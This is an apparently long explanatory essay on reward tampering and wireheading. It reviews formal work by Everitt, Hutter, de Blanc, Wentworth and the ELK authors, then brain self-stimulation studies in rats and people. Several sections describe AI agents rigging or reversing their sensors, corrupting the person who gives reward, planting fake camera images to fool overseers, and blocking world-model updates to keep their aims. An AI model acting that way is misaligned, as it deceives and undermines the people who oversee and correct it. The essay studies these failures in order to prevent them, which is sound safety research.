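The bottom row fails this test. Of the two actions left, the neutral position is better by 1/3, so the agent chooses it. The test needs only the two sets of probabilities, so the designer doesn't have to list the actions that count as tampering or find the sensor in the agent's representation of the world.

The theorem that this always works takes two steps. When the predictions agree, averaging the agent's later beliefs over the possible signals gives back its prior:

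$$\sum_r B(r \mid s)\,C(u \mid s,r) = \sum_r C(u)\,C(r \mid s,u) = C(u)$$

Here $C(r \mid s,u)$ is 1 if $u(s) = r$ and 0 otherwise. Substituting $C(u)$ into the value formula removes the signal altogether:

$$V(a) = \sum_{s,u} B(s \mid a)\,C(u)\,u(s)$$

The agent therefore chooses the action it expects to lead to the best state, judged by its current beliefs about what the person wants. It can still learn from the signal it receives. If it loses with an intact sensor and receives −1, it concludes that $u_1$ is correct. Everitt and Hutter compare this with opening a fridge. Deciding to look inside shouldn't change anyone's estimate of whether there is milk, but seeing the milk should.

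Some tampering can pass the test. Suppose the agent thought $u_1$ and $u_2$ equally likely and reversed its sensor, swapping −1 and +1. It would predict each signal with probability 1/2, as it would with an intact sensor, so the action would pass. The theorem implies that the agent gains nothing by reversing the sensor, but if it did so anyway, it would learn the opposite of what the person wanted. Everitt and Hutter handle such cases by assuming that the agent won't interfere with its sensor unless it has a reason to.

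Everitt and Hutter also assume that $B$ and $C$ agree whenever the sensor is intact and that at least one action passes the test. A designer who has $B$ could estimate $C$ from a few states in which the sensor is known to be intact. This involves solving linear equations that match the predicted probability of each signal to the prior probabilities of the utility functions that would produce it. They don't know how well the theorem holds when the match is only approximate.

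The choice of candidate utility functions also matters. Under one candidate, a state might be good if the sensor reports a high number in it. This is formally a function of the state, because the state includes the sensor, and no signal could be evidence against it. An agent that gave this candidate enough weight could still have a reason to rig its sensor. To exclude this possibility, Everitt and Hutter consider candidates that depend only on the rest of the state.

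Dewey proposed a more general kind of *value learner*, which weighs a pool of possible utility functions by their probabilities given what it has observed. *value learners and wireheading* credits him with the point that, if those probabilities are well behaved, the agent can't deliberately act to make one of the functions more probable. The essay adds that this helps only if people understand and trust the overall function the agent applies at the end. An agent that starts with one utility function and updates it by rules as observations arrive could drift towards something like wireheading.

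An agent could also corrupt the person who gives the reward. Everitt and Hutter's model excludes this by assuming that the inner reward is always correct, so the agent can corrupt only its sensor. *Embedded Agency* warns that an observation-utility agent might give people a drug if that made its job easier.

Everitt and colleagues later described a way to limit this kind of influence. Their agent predicts which reward function the user would have chosen if the agent had followed a fixed, harmless policy, and then pursues that function in the real world. In the grid, the harmless policy could be to go to the user and stay there. The agent predicts that the user would then have set the program to reward diamonds, so it collects diamonds. Its effect on the real user can't change what would have happened under the harmless policy. But the agent needs a reliable model of how the user makes corrections,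 and it may ignore a real correction that the user wouldn't have made in the imagined case.

The theorem covers only one action followed by one reward, and Everitt and Hutter leave the proof for longer sequences to future work. They point out that an agent that maximized the last formula directly and updated $C(u)$ after each reward would have a slightly different goal at every step, and so would have a reason to prevent its own learning. Their constrained agent instead takes its later learning into account when it plans.

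### From designs to trained agents

None of these results comes from a trained agent. Hibbard worked through his two environments by hand and used a short program to check 1,458 candidate rules and confirm that he had found the shortest model. Everitt and colleagues reasoned from causal diagrams. They published code for the version of their grid with the user and the reversible values, and named practical algorithms and experimental tests as the next step.

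Everitt and Hutter ran a small simulation with 20 states, each combining one of five situations with one of four sensor settings: intact, reversed, fixed at the lowest reward of −3, or fixed at the highest reward of 3. The agents could go straight to any state, and ten utility functions were possible. The ordinary reinforcement learner always chose a state with the sensor fixed at 3. The constrained agent worked out $C$ from two states with intact sensors, then chose among the actions that passed the test. In most versions, only actions that left the sensor intact passed. This confirms the algebra, but both agents began with accurate beliefs about what each action would do, which a trained agent would have to learn.

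More recent systems have some of the necessary parts. In DreamerV3, published in 2025, the current reward predictor scores imagined latent states. This resembles the bottom right cell of the table, except that the predictor keeps learning to match the recorded signal. After a few evenings with the lens covered, it would give covered-lens states a score of 1. A designer could instead train the predictor only on records made with a clear lens and then stop it from learning. Covering the lens would then score well only if the frozen predictor happened to give high scores to latent states unlike any in its training. In a trained network, the condition that belief states be read correctly means that the predictor must not make this error.

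Africa and Ting (2026) tested a simpler remedy on language models, basing the reward on an external score instead of the model's own grade. Grade inflation on summarization was lower, but the external score was still a signal that a model could learn to raise without writing a better summary.

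## How values over inferred states can still go wrong

An agent that uses its current rule to score the states it infers has no incentive to cover its camera or rewrite the rule. Everitt and colleagues reached this result by assuming that the agent's beliefs keep the same meaning, that the scoring rule interprets them correctly, and that observations can reveal whether the agent has done its task. Any of these assumptions can fail. Some of the resulting failures also affect agents that only maximize reward, while others affect only agents that value something else.

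### Pleasant beliefs

Suppose the shelving robot can't see the shelf and estimates how many mugs are in place from a log of past attempts, which shows six successes in ten. If it scores tonight's outcome by the estimate it will hold tonight, it should delete the four failures, because a log of six successes in six attempts will make it think every mug is on the shelf. As with erasing its memory of the photograph, deleting the records gains nothing if the robot scores the outcome by how many mugs it now predicts will be on the shelf. Deleting them may even lower that score, since a robot that thinks its grip is perfect has no reason to practise.

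People may do something similar. Brunnermeier and Parker (2005), in *Optimal Expectations*, asked which beliefs would serve a person best if looking forward to good things is itself a pleasure. The person in their model always takes the action that looks best by their own beliefs. Well-being is the average of how things feel over time, including the anticipation. In a simple case where the person acts and anticipates in one period and gets the outcome in the next, it is proportional to

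$$W = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\hat E[u] + E[u]\right)$$

where $\hat E$ uses the person's beliefs and $E$ uses the true probabilities.

A baker is preparing for a fair that draws a crowd half the time. A crowd is worth 2 to her. She should bake a full batch if a crowd comes and nothing if it doesn't, and she loses the square of the difference between the fraction of a batch she bakes and the fraction she should have baked. The best fraction to bake equals the probability she assigns to a crowd.

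| Her probability of a crowd | What she looks forward to | What she gets on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (accurate) | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.6 | 0.96 | 0.74 |
| 0.8 | 1.44 | 0.66 |

Raising her belief from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.21 to the anticipation and takes only 0.01 off the results. Near the best decision, a small mistake barely worsens the results, while even slight optimism makes anticipation noticeably more pleasant. Brunnermeier and Parker show that this holds quite generally. In one of their examples, investors can buy an asset that does well with probability 0.75, or bet against it. In equilibrium, all of them get that probability wrong, with 78% putting it at 0.82 and buying the asset, and the other 22% putting it at 0.38 and betting against it.

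The evidence for the model is indirect. The model fits findings that people are most optimistic when their forecasts have no consequences for them, and that weather forecasters and people who set gambling odds are accurate. Under the model, true beliefs would be best if well-being depended only on the final outcome. This is why it helps a robot to score predicted states instead of future beliefs.

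That remedy covers only what the agent plans to do. The people in Brunnermeier and Parker's model never decide to fool themselves, because an unconscious process sets their beliefs. Likewise, if a designer let the score train the world model, training would favour beliefs that score well, and the robot would become optimistic without planning to.

An agent that values the reward signal has a reason to fake that signal, but it gains nothing from this kind of self-deception, because believing that a reward will come doesn't make it come.

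### The same belief in a different code

A reward function defined over an agent's beliefs has to match how the agent stores them. Suppose the robot's world model stores two numbers, the probability that the mug is on the shelf and the probability that it isn't, and the reward is the first number. If the robot is 90% sure that the mug is on the shelf, it stores (0.9, 0.1) and gets a reward of 0.9. Everitt and colleagues point out that another model could store the same belief in the opposite order, as (0.1, 0.9), and the same reward function would then give the robot 0.1.

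The robot's behaviour would reverse too. Under the old code, trying to shelve the mug is worth 0.6 and leaving it on the table is worth 0. Under the new code, trying is worth 0.4 and leaving it is worth 1. The code could change because the agent interfered with its model or because the model went through more training.

Suppose engineers plan to install a new world model tonight. It stores the two numbers in the opposite order from the current one, but it would raise the robot's success rate from 60% to 90%.

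| Tonight | Tomorrow | Chance of a mug on the shelf |
|---|---|---|
| The robot blocks the update | It tries with its old skill | 0.6 |
| The robot accepts the update | It leaves the mug on the table | 0 |
| The robot accepts the update, and someone changes the reward function to match | It tries with its new skill | 0.9 |

Everitt and colleagues make two claims about such cases. Both assume that the reward function is fixed and that the world model affects the world only through the agent's actions. Under their Claim 8, an agent that considers how its later self will choose may have a reason to preserve its world model, because a later self with a different model could pursue something else. With the reward function fixed, the robot would block the update. If it could also change the reward function to match the new model, it would prefer the option in the last row, which keeps its aim and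 adds the new skill.

Claim 9 concerns an agent that plans as though its present model will choose all its later actions and doesn't expect to learn anything from seeing its later models. This robot expects to succeed 60% of the time whatever happens tonight, so it has no reason to influence the update. The next morning, it leaves the mug on the table. Its indifference keeps it from obstructing the engineers, but it's up to them to notice that the reward function no longer fits.

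An agent whose reward comes straight from the camera program avoids this problem. It may have to relearn its value estimates when it gets a new world model, but the rewards it learns from stay the same.

### Ontological crises

Translating a utility function into a new model that divides up the world differently is harder than correcting two swapped numbers. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagines an agent that knows classical physics and aims to keep a region at a certain temperature, which its designers defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, where atoms are not basic or clearly defined objects, so its goal refers to things that its new model may not contain. De Blanc calls this an *ontological crisis*, an ontology being the set of things that exist according to a model.

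His proposed solution is to translate each state of the new model into a probability distribution over states of the old one. If $\phi$ is the translation and $U$ the old utility function, the agent scores a new state by the average of $U$ over the old states that $\phi$ assigns to it. To find $\phi$, de Blanc also looks for a translation $\phi^{-1}$ in the other direction (not always an exact inverse) and chooses the pair that lets each model imitate the other as closely as possible. For any action $x$, the new model's transitions $T_1^x$ should be close to the result of translating into the old model, applying the action there and translating back:

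$$T_1^x \approx \phi^{-1}\, T_0^x\, \phi$$

The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should predict similar observations.

He tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. It then discovers that the corridor has five places. The third column of the table gives his result. The last column applies the same translation to an agent whose original goal was the third place, a case he doesn't discuss.

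| Place in the new model | Place in the old model | Utility if the goal was the right end | Utility if the goal was the third place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The goal of being at the right end carries over clearly to the new corridor because the agent can see when it is there. The goal of being at the third place is ambiguous. In the old corridor, that place was both two steps from the left end and one step from the right end. In the new corridor, those are two different places, and the old utility function didn't specify which one mattered. The translation maps the goal to the place nearer the right end, but someone who had put a charger two steps from the left end would want the other.

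De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. His search found several solutions even for the corridor, and the method would take too long on large models. He notes that a designer could avoid the crisis by defining utility over the agent's observations, which stay the same when its model changes. He rejects this because a reward signal is only a stand-in for the changes people want, and the agent may try to manipulate it. The crisis therefore comes from valuing states, although an agent that values observations would face a smaller version of it if someone replaced its sensors, a case de Blanc leaves open.

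### What a utility function refers to

De Blanc's agent at least has both models written out. Nobody has written out the model in a person's head, and Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, argues that human values are defined in terms of that model. He describes a person as an agent whose world model consists mostly of *latent variables*, things the person infers and never observes directly. Trees, cars and other people's happiness are all latent variables in this sense. The person chooses actions to maximize

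$$E[u(X) \mid M]$$

where $X$ stands for the latent variables and $M$ for the person's model. An AI that is supposed to help has to work out what $X$ refers to outside the model.

Wentworth believes that people's values concern the real world, since people want others to be happy, not just to seem happy. But he also believes that those values take their inputs from a mental model, and he finds the two hard to reconcile because some of the inputs may have no counterpart in the world. Someone who cares about the happiness of ghosts wants the ghosts to be happy, but if there are no ghosts, it is unclear what an AI should do for this person. The answer may also differ between people, since on learning the truth, one might stop caring and another might decide that what mattered all along was remembering the dead.

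Wentworth's other examples involve things that do exist. In one, an AI shows people pictures from several possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. Some worlds contain a genocide in a country that gets little attention. People give low ranks to the worlds whose pictures include mass graves, but miss the killings the pictures don't show. The AI concludes that people mainly object to seeing mass graves in the news.

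Asking people to rank the AI's possible actions would avoid the pictures, but people can't predict all the consequences of those actions. Some actions may not even fit into their model of the world, just as genetic engineering would not have fitted into a premodern one. Studying people's behaviour instead would reveal nothing about how much they value the happiness of strangers whom their choices never affect.

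An AI that predicts with the person's model takes over its mistakes, but if it predicts with its own model instead, it may not find the things the person cares about there. Hibbard's agent, which had to locate John Smith's health in a model it had learned, faced a fairly mild form of the second problem, because any model that predicts hospital visits well probably contains something that corresponds to a patient's health.

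Wentworth sees some hope in cases like that. The concept of a tree picks out a pattern that occurs in many places, and examining one tree tells you something about others. A very different mind would have reason to notice the same pattern because it helps with prediction. Wentworth and David Lorell have since studied *natural latents*, latent variables that stay the same across different models of the world. The review page *Natural abstractions* lists their work beside several other mathematical approaches and estimates that the equivalent of one to ten full-time people work on the subject. In June 2026, *A Test Suite for Concepts* reported big gaps in this literature, with too few good examples and only loose arguments connecting them to the mathematics. A designer can't yet rely on the theory to find the mug in a trained network.

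An agent that maximizes a reward number doesn't need such a theory, because someone else has written a program that computes the number from what the camera sees. The designer of that program faces the difficulty instead, and has to decide what in the camera's picture counts as a mug.

### Rewards that fit two worlds

Even if everyone agrees on what the utility function refers to, the agent's evidence may fit more than one state of the world. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, studied this problem for rewards. In their model, each state $s$ has a true reward $\dot R(s)$ between 0 and 1, but the agent sees only

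$$\hat R(s) = C_s(\dot R(s))$$

where $C_s$ stands for anything that might distort the reward in that state, from a software bug to deliberate tampering. They measure an agent's performance by its *regret*, the amount of true reward it loses compared with the best agent that knows the truth from the start.

One of their examples is a household robot that gets the maximum reward in the shower because water short-circuits its sensor. Suppose the robot observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0.8 when it bakes cakes. Either of these worlds could produce those numbers:

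| | Observed reward | True reward in world A | True reward in world B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing in the shower | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Baking cakes | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

In world A, the shower corrupts the reward and the kitchen doesn't. In world B, the kitchen corrupts it and the shower doesn't. The robot sees the same rewards in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both. If it always bakes, it loses 0.8 per step in world B, and if it always showers, it loses the same amount in world A. Choosing each half the time limits the loss to 0.4 per step in either world, which is the best it can guarantee.

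The general result is a *no-free-lunch theorem*. If any true reward function and any corruption are possible, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent. The proof pairs every world with another in which each true reward $r$ becomes $1-r$ and the corruption makes the observed rewards the same, as in the table. Whatever the agent does, its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1 per step, so doing well in one means doing badly in the other.

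The theorem's result isn't surprising, because the theorem allows corruption to break every link between observed and true reward. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues then made the problem much easier by letting only a few states be corrupt, making high rewards common and allowing the agent to reach any state and stay there. In the worst case, an ordinary reinforcement learner still loses $1 - 1/n$ per step in the long run, where $n$ is the number of states that might be corrupt. So does an agent that uses the observed reward only as evidence about the true one. With ten states that might be corrupt, each agent loses 0.9 per step.

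The agent that treats reward as evidence fails because it eventually settles on whichever state seems most likely to be good. That state may be corrupt, and the agent has no way to find out. Treating a signal as evidence helps only if the agent can check it against something else. This requirement limits the protection offered by de Font-Reaulx's account of reward, and by Everitt and Hutter's agent if its assumptions about the sensor fail.

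An ordinary reinforcement learner learns a state's reward only while it is in that state, so it never encounters evidence that the reward is inflated. The 2017 paper's solution is to let the agent also learn about states from other sources, such as a supervisor's choices, stories about what people value, or an occasional careful evaluation by a person.

Suppose there are two states, each truly worth 0 or 1, and the agent knows that at most one is corrupt, meaning that it distorts what the agent learns there. If the agent receives reports in both states that the first is worth 0 and the second is worth 1, those values must be correct, because both states would have to be corrupt for either value to be wrong. An ordinary learner would receive the report about each state only in that state, so it could rule out just one of the four possibilities, that the first is worth 1 and the second is worth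 0.

More generally, if at most $q$ states are corrupt, the agent can learn a state's true reward by observing it from more than $2q$ states, because most of those observations will be accurate. One observation from a state known not to be corrupt is also enough. If every state meets one of these conditions, the average regret of the agent that treats reward as evidence falls to zero over time. For the mug, three cameras would be enough if the robot could falsify the image from at most one.

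The vote fails when the same error affects most of the sources. A supervisor with mistaken views about nutrition will give bad advice about cake in every room. It also fails if the agent can corrupt more sources than the designer allowed for. Agents that value signals and agents that value states both face this failure because they depend on evidence that may be false.

### Reporting the facts or what people would believe

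A designer could also try to use what the agent knows. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes the SmartVault, a hypothetical building full of sensors and machinery that an AI operates to protect a diamond. A learned model predicts what the camera will show after any sequence of actions. People judge the predicted videos, another model learns to imitate their judgments, and the system searches for actions whose predicted videos look good.

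Many of the possible plans are too complicated for anyone to follow. One might let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. The predicted video would look fine, but to predict it correctly, the model must in some way represent what happens to the camera. Christiano and colleagues ask how to get the model to report this.

The obvious method is to add a part to the model, the *reporter*, that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" It has access to everything the model has inferred. People train the reporter on simple cases, where they know the right answer, and hope that it will also answer honestly in complicated ones.

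The training could instead produce a reporter that predicts what a person would conclude from the video. Christiano and colleagues call this reporter the *human simulator*. They want a reporter that translates the model's own understanding into human terms, which they call the *direct translator*.

| What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays on the pedestal | Yes | Yes |
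| A thief takes it in full view | No | No |
| A thief takes it after clumsily covering the camera | No | No |
| A thief takes it and leaves a flawless fake image | No | Yes |

The training data contain only cases like the first three, so both reporters get perfect scores. If the labelers make mistakes, the human simulator scores higher because it reproduces their mistakes.

The difference between a direct translator and a human simulator matters for any agent whose utility function depends on the reporter's answers. If the reporter is a direct translator, the agent values the diamond's safety. If it is a human simulator, the agent values what someone watching the video would believe, which gives it a reason to fool that person. The designer might still think the agent is scoring the hidden state.

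More cameras would help, especially if they watched one another. Christiano and colleagues don't want to depend on this, because a capable enough system might find plans that fool every camera. They also think it would be dangerous to need ever more sensors to protect the diamond from the system guarding it. Their objection also applies to majority voting, which works only while the number of corrupt sources stays below a known limit.

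The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a contest proposal that received an honourable mention. Two worlds can produce identical videos even if the diamond is safe in one and, in the other, someone has stolen it and hacked the camera. The human simulator must give the same answer in both, so a designer could reward reporters whose answers depend on what is really happening. A reporter might still earn the reward by responding to some other difference between the worlds, such as which doors are open.

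In 2021, Christiano and colleagues hoped that within a year they would either make significant progress on the problem or understand clearly why it was hard. In June 2026, Friedl and colleagues were still working on a formal statement of it, using the causal influence diagrams that Everitt and colleagues had applied to reward tampering.

### Plans that exploit mistakes

Even an honest reporter will make some mistakes, as will any learned model of the world. A planner is especially likely to choose plans affected by these mistakes, because it searches for the plan with the highest estimated value, and an estimate can be high either because the plan is good or because the estimate is wrong.

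Suppose that every available plan is really worth 0.5, and that the agent's estimates contain normally distributed random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the agent considers 10 plans, the highest estimate will be about 0.65 on average. With 1,000 plans, it will be about 0.82, and with a million, about 0.99. Although the estimates are accurate on average, the agent overestimates the plan it chooses by more as it considers more plans.

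In the SmartVault, the search could exploit mistakes in either learned model. It might find a plan for which the first model predicts the wrong video, or one that produces a bizarre video that the second model rates highly but no person would approve. An agent with belief-based rewards could likewise aim for belief states that its reward function scores incorrectly. Everitt and colleagues' proof that such an agent has no reason to tamper doesn't rule this out, because the agent leaves its reward process and world model alone, which means it isn't tampering.

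Every agent that plans with a learned model has this problem, but an agent that values the reward signal can discover its mistake by carrying out the plan. If it receives 0.5 instead of 0.99, it lowers its estimate. An agent that values states can correct its predictions in the same way, but not its scoring rule. If the rule gives 0.99 to a worthless state, the agent reaches that state, finds it as predicted and still scores it at 0.99, so someone outside the agent has to notice the mistake. In this respect a reward signal has an advantage, at least while the signal is accurate and the plan does no permanent damage.

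One remedy is to search less hard. A *quantilizer* picks at random from the plans that score well, instead of taking the best one. Suppose 1,000 good plans score at least 0.9 but below 1, and five bad plans score 1 by mistake. An agent that maximizes its score always picks a bad plan, while a quantilizer choosing from all 1,005 picks one about 0.5% of the time. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues found that quantilizing can make an agent more robust when good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones. But over 200 independent choices, the chance of picking at least one bad plan rises to about 63%. A designer can also train several models and distrust plans they disagree about, although this misses any mistake that all the models share.

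Recent agents reduce errors in the world model but do not solve the problem of how to score the states it infers. DreamerV3 keeps training on the results of its actions, so it can correct a false prediction after acting on it. Dreamer 4 had no such check while it learned from recordings. In *Minecraft*, the game's code defines what counts as a diamond, but an agent guarding a real diamond needs a scoring rule for situations its designers never examined.

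Christiano and colleagues hope that an honest reporter would let people keep using powerful search without giving the system a reason to undermine its sensors. But if the search uses the reporter's answers to compare plans, it will favour plans the reporter wrongly approves. The reporter would have to be reliable on the plans the search selects, which is harder than being reliable on typical plans.

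## Wireheading in animals and people

Mice and rats appear to predict reward from inferred states, yet rats will press a lever thousands of times an hour for a small electric current in the brain. Pressing the lever brings no food, water or company, and a rat that keeps track of the world should be able to tell that it doesn't. These experiments gave wireheading its name, and retellings often exaggerate them.

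### What the rats did

James Olds and Peter Milner, of McGill University in Montreal, found the effect by accident. The National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1999) recounts how Olds gave a rat brief shocks through an electrode in its brain while it explored an open field. The rat kept returning to where it had received the last shock. An X-ray suggested that the electrode's tip was in or near the septal area, just above the hypothalamus, but *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* notes that nobody verified this definitively.

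Olds and Milner then let rats switch on the current themselves. NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954* explains that each rat had three hours in which pressing a lever delivered a pulse, followed by half an hour in which it delivered none. They measured the share of 30-second intervals in which the rat pressed at least once. A rat that pressed only twice a minute could score 100%, so a high score does not necessarily mean rapid pressing.

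Frantic pressing did turn up later, at some sites. Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, gives these rates:

| Where the current went | Presses per hour |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (after the first hour) | 5 or fewer |
| Front of the forebrain | about 200 |
| Front of the hypothalamus | 400 to 1,100 |
| Back of the hypothalamus | often about 5,000 |
| Part of the midbrain | up to 7,000 |

In an early survey of 76 electrodes, rats sought the current at 36 sites and avoided it at 11. The other 29 had no clear effect. The rewarding sites covered a large part of the brain, so "the pleasure centre" is a poor name for what Olds and Milner found.

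Olds writes that rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus, left with the lever for a day or two, kept pressing as long as their bodies allowed. In the best-known version of the story, the rats pressed until they died, but one of these rats pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then started again. Rats with electrodes in the forebrain seemed to get enough. One pressed 1,000 times whether it had the lever for an hour a day or for 24 hours.

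Valenstein and Beer (1964), in *Continuous opportunity for reinforcing brain stimulation*, gave a rat 20 days of continuous access to a lever that stimulated its brain. The rat averaged 29.2 presses a minute, or about 840,000 over the 20 days, and showed no sign of stopping when the experimenters ended the test. It must have taken breaks to drink, because a rat can't live for 20 days without water.

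The claim about starvation has a better basis. In 1965, Aryeh Routtenberg and Janet Lindy gave rats a short daily session in which they could press one lever for food or another for electrical stimulation of the brain. Some with electrodes in the hypothalamus spent so much of the session pressing for stimulation that they would have starved. The short session matters because these rats had no other time to eat.

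*Feasibility and Safety of Continuous and Chronic Bilateral Deep Brain Stimulation* claims to refute the idea that the reward of stimulation trumps the need to eat. Rats received continuous current for up to six weeks in a fibre tract that supports vigorous self-stimulation. They lost weight at first, stabilized within three weeks and then gained weight. This suggests that the current itself does little lasting harm. But the rats got the current without pressing anything, so the experiment didn't test whether they would choose stimulation over food.

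Rats don't always choose the strongest brain-stimulating current. *Stein & Ray (1959) Figure 1* plots the choices of two rats with two levers. Both levers delivered the same pulses, but one raised the current slightly and the other lowered it. By switching between them, each rat kept the current within a narrow range for hours. A stronger current might have spread to sites where stimulation is unpleasant, so the result doesn't necessarily mean that the rats wanted only a limited amount of reward.

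Within its range, the current works much like other rewards. Olds reports that rats crossed an electrified grid to reach it, and tolerated more painful shocks than rats that hadn't eaten for 24 hours would tolerate for food. Hunger made rats press faster at some sites, and testosterone made castrated males press faster at others. Where one of these increased pressing, the other tended to reduce it. The current seems to act on the brain's system for valuing food or sex according to the body's present condition.

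### An error with no cause in the world

An electric current excites every kind of nerve cell near the electrode, so Olds's rats can't show what dopamine does by itself. Experimenters can now make dopamine neurons sensitive to light and use light to activate only those neurons. *Phasic excitation of ventral tegmental dopamine neurons* describes eight mice with two levers, neither of which triggered stimulation in the first two sessions. One lever then triggered about half a second of light pulses in the midbrain. The mice pressed that lever more and more over the next three sessions, and then their pressing levelled off.

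In 2015, Vincent Pascoli, Christian Lüscher and colleagues tested how much mice would put up with for this stimulation. All the mice learned to press for it. When a press could also bring a mild electric shock to the feet, some stopped and others continued. In the team's 2018 follow-up, about 60% continued. The difference was partly due to connections from the orbitofrontal cortex to the dorsal striatum, a region involved in habits. These connections were stronger in the mice that continued. Strengthening them in mice that had stopped made those mice press despite the shocks, and weakening them in mice that had continued had the opposite effect.

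Better inference would not have helped these animals. Suppose that a rat learns by the belief-state rule, and that the stimulation adds an amount $D$ to the reward prediction error. The value of each state then changes by

$$w(s) \leftarrow w(s) + \alpha\, b(s)\,(\delta + D)$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. The belief $b(s)$ determines which states get the credit, but it has no effect on $D$. If the rat is certain that it is at a lever with a wire to its brain and that there is no food, the value of exactly that state rises by $\alpha D$. If it can't tell which of two levers has the wire, both states gain a share. A rat with better beliefs learns faster which lever to press.

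In Everitt and colleagues' terms, the electrode is closer to function tampering than to input tampering, because the rat still perceives the box correctly. The learning rule has no term for the source of a prediction error, so a rat whose choices followed this rule would learn to value the lever even if it understood electrodes.

The rats used what they had learned about their surroundings. In one of the experiments that Olds reviews, hungry rats ran a maze to reach a pedal that delivered current. Their first run of the day took more than 100 seconds on day one and 12 seconds on day four. They had not yet received any current that day, so they were running towards something they expected. In Olds's account, reprinted in HedWeb's *James Olds*, a rat pressed the lever about seven more times after the experimenter turned off the current, then went to sleep. It may have inferred that the lever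 no longer worked, or its value estimate may simply have fallen.

### Redish's model and the blocking test

Many addictive drugs raise dopamine levels, and in 2004 the neuroscientist David Redish proposed that they work like an injected error that never goes away. In the rule above, $D$ has the same long-run effect as an ordinary reward. As the value of the lever rises, $\delta$ becomes negative, and eventually it cancels $D$. Redish changed the formula so that it can't:

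$$\delta_{\text{drug}} = \max(\delta + D,\; D)$$

The error is now at least $D$ every time, whatever the animal expected. Suppose $D = 1$, the drug has no other effect, nothing of value follows it, and the learning rate is 0.2.

| Times taken | Value, if learning can cancel $D$ | Value in Redish's model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 0.99 | 4.0 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 20.0 |

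The two versions make different predictions about blocking. Suppose a tone comes before the drug 20 times, and then a light accompanies the tone. In the middle column, the tone already predicts 0.99, so the remaining error is 0.01 and the light gains almost no value. In Redish's model, the error is still 1, so the light gains value as if the animal had learned nothing about the tone. His model therefore predicts that learning about a drug can't be blocked.

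Leigh Panlilio and colleagues tested this in 2007 with rats that gave themselves cocaine. Some first learned that a tone went with the drug, and then the drug came with both the tone and a light. The light later had much less effect on these rats than on rats that hadn't learned about the tone first, so blocking had occurred, contrary to the prediction.

This is evidence against the simplest form of Redish's model, at least for cocaine. Pascoli's mice don't fit it well either. A value that grows without limit should eventually outweigh any fixed shock, but about 40% of the mice stopped, though they may not have had enough stimulation. Elizabeth Steinberg's rats learned about a blocked cue when she stimulated their dopamine neurons, but this doesn't settle the question because the stimulation began only when the second cue did, so it was unexpected under either formula. A direct test would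 pair the stimulation with the first cue as well.

If the brain can learn to expect cocaine, the drug acts more like a very large reward than like a fault in how the brain measures reward. The value the brain learns for the drug then levels off, but it is still dangerous if it is much higher than the value of everything else in the user's life, for example 1 compared with 0.3.

### People with electrodes

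Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, in *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (1986), describe a 48-year-old woman whose doctors had implanted an electrode in her thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, to relieve chronic pain. She could adjust the current with a dial. The stimulation also gave her erotic sensations, and she came to use it compulsively.

Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) quotes the case report. At the worst times, the woman stimulated herself all day and neglected her hygiene and her family. She developed a chronic sore on the finger that turned the dial, and she often tampered with the device to increase the current. She had attacks of anxiety and became almost completely inactive. At times she begged others to limit her access to the stimulator, but she always soon demanded it back.

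Portenoy and colleagues conclude that people can become addicted to deep brain stimulation. One patient is enough to establish this, though not to show how common it is. The patient also sometimes asked to give up the device, which she would have had no reason to do if she had judged every plan by the strength of the next sensation. She may have been thinking of her family, or she may have wanted relief from the anxiety, which would mean she cared about how she felt over a longer period. Either way, the judgment that led her to give up the device differed from whatever made her demand it back.

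It is also risky to assume that people press only for stimulation that feels good. Robert Heath's *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* (1963) describes two patients who stimulated themselves at high rates for reasons other than pleasure. Unlike Olds's rats, one patient could explain why he kept pressing. The current seemed to bring him close to recalling a memory, and he wanted to recall it.

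### Fooling the senses

Sweeteners and virtual-reality headsets act on the senses without altering the brain's wiring, so knowing the truth is more likely to help. Someone who knows they are seeing a pile of money through a headset assigns almost no probability to the money being real, so a value estimate based on that belief does not change.

| What is false | Example | What knowing the truth can correct |
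|---|---|---|
| The observation | Money in a headset | The belief, and with it the value estimate |
| The sign of a benefit | A calorie-free sweetener | The belief about the food, though it still tastes sweet |
| The prediction error | An electrode at a lever | The belief about the lever, but not the error |

Sweeteners are an intermediate case because a sweet taste seems rewarding in itself, regardless of what the food later does in the body. A hiker who needs energy can read the label and buy the drink with sugar in it. At home, the same person may prefer the drink with sweetener, knowing it has no sugar.

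De Font-Reaulx compares manufactured reward to an optical illusion, which people can discount once they know its source. The comparison is apt, but it also shows that this knowledge gives only limited protection. A carpenter who knows that two lines are equal still sees one as longer, but can avoid cutting the wrong length by going by the ruler. Portenoy's patient kept turning the dial even though she knew exactly where her sensations came from.

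### The experience machine

In 1974, the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked. They would float in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains, thinking they were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick expected readers to refuse to plug in, and concluded that people care about more than what they experience.

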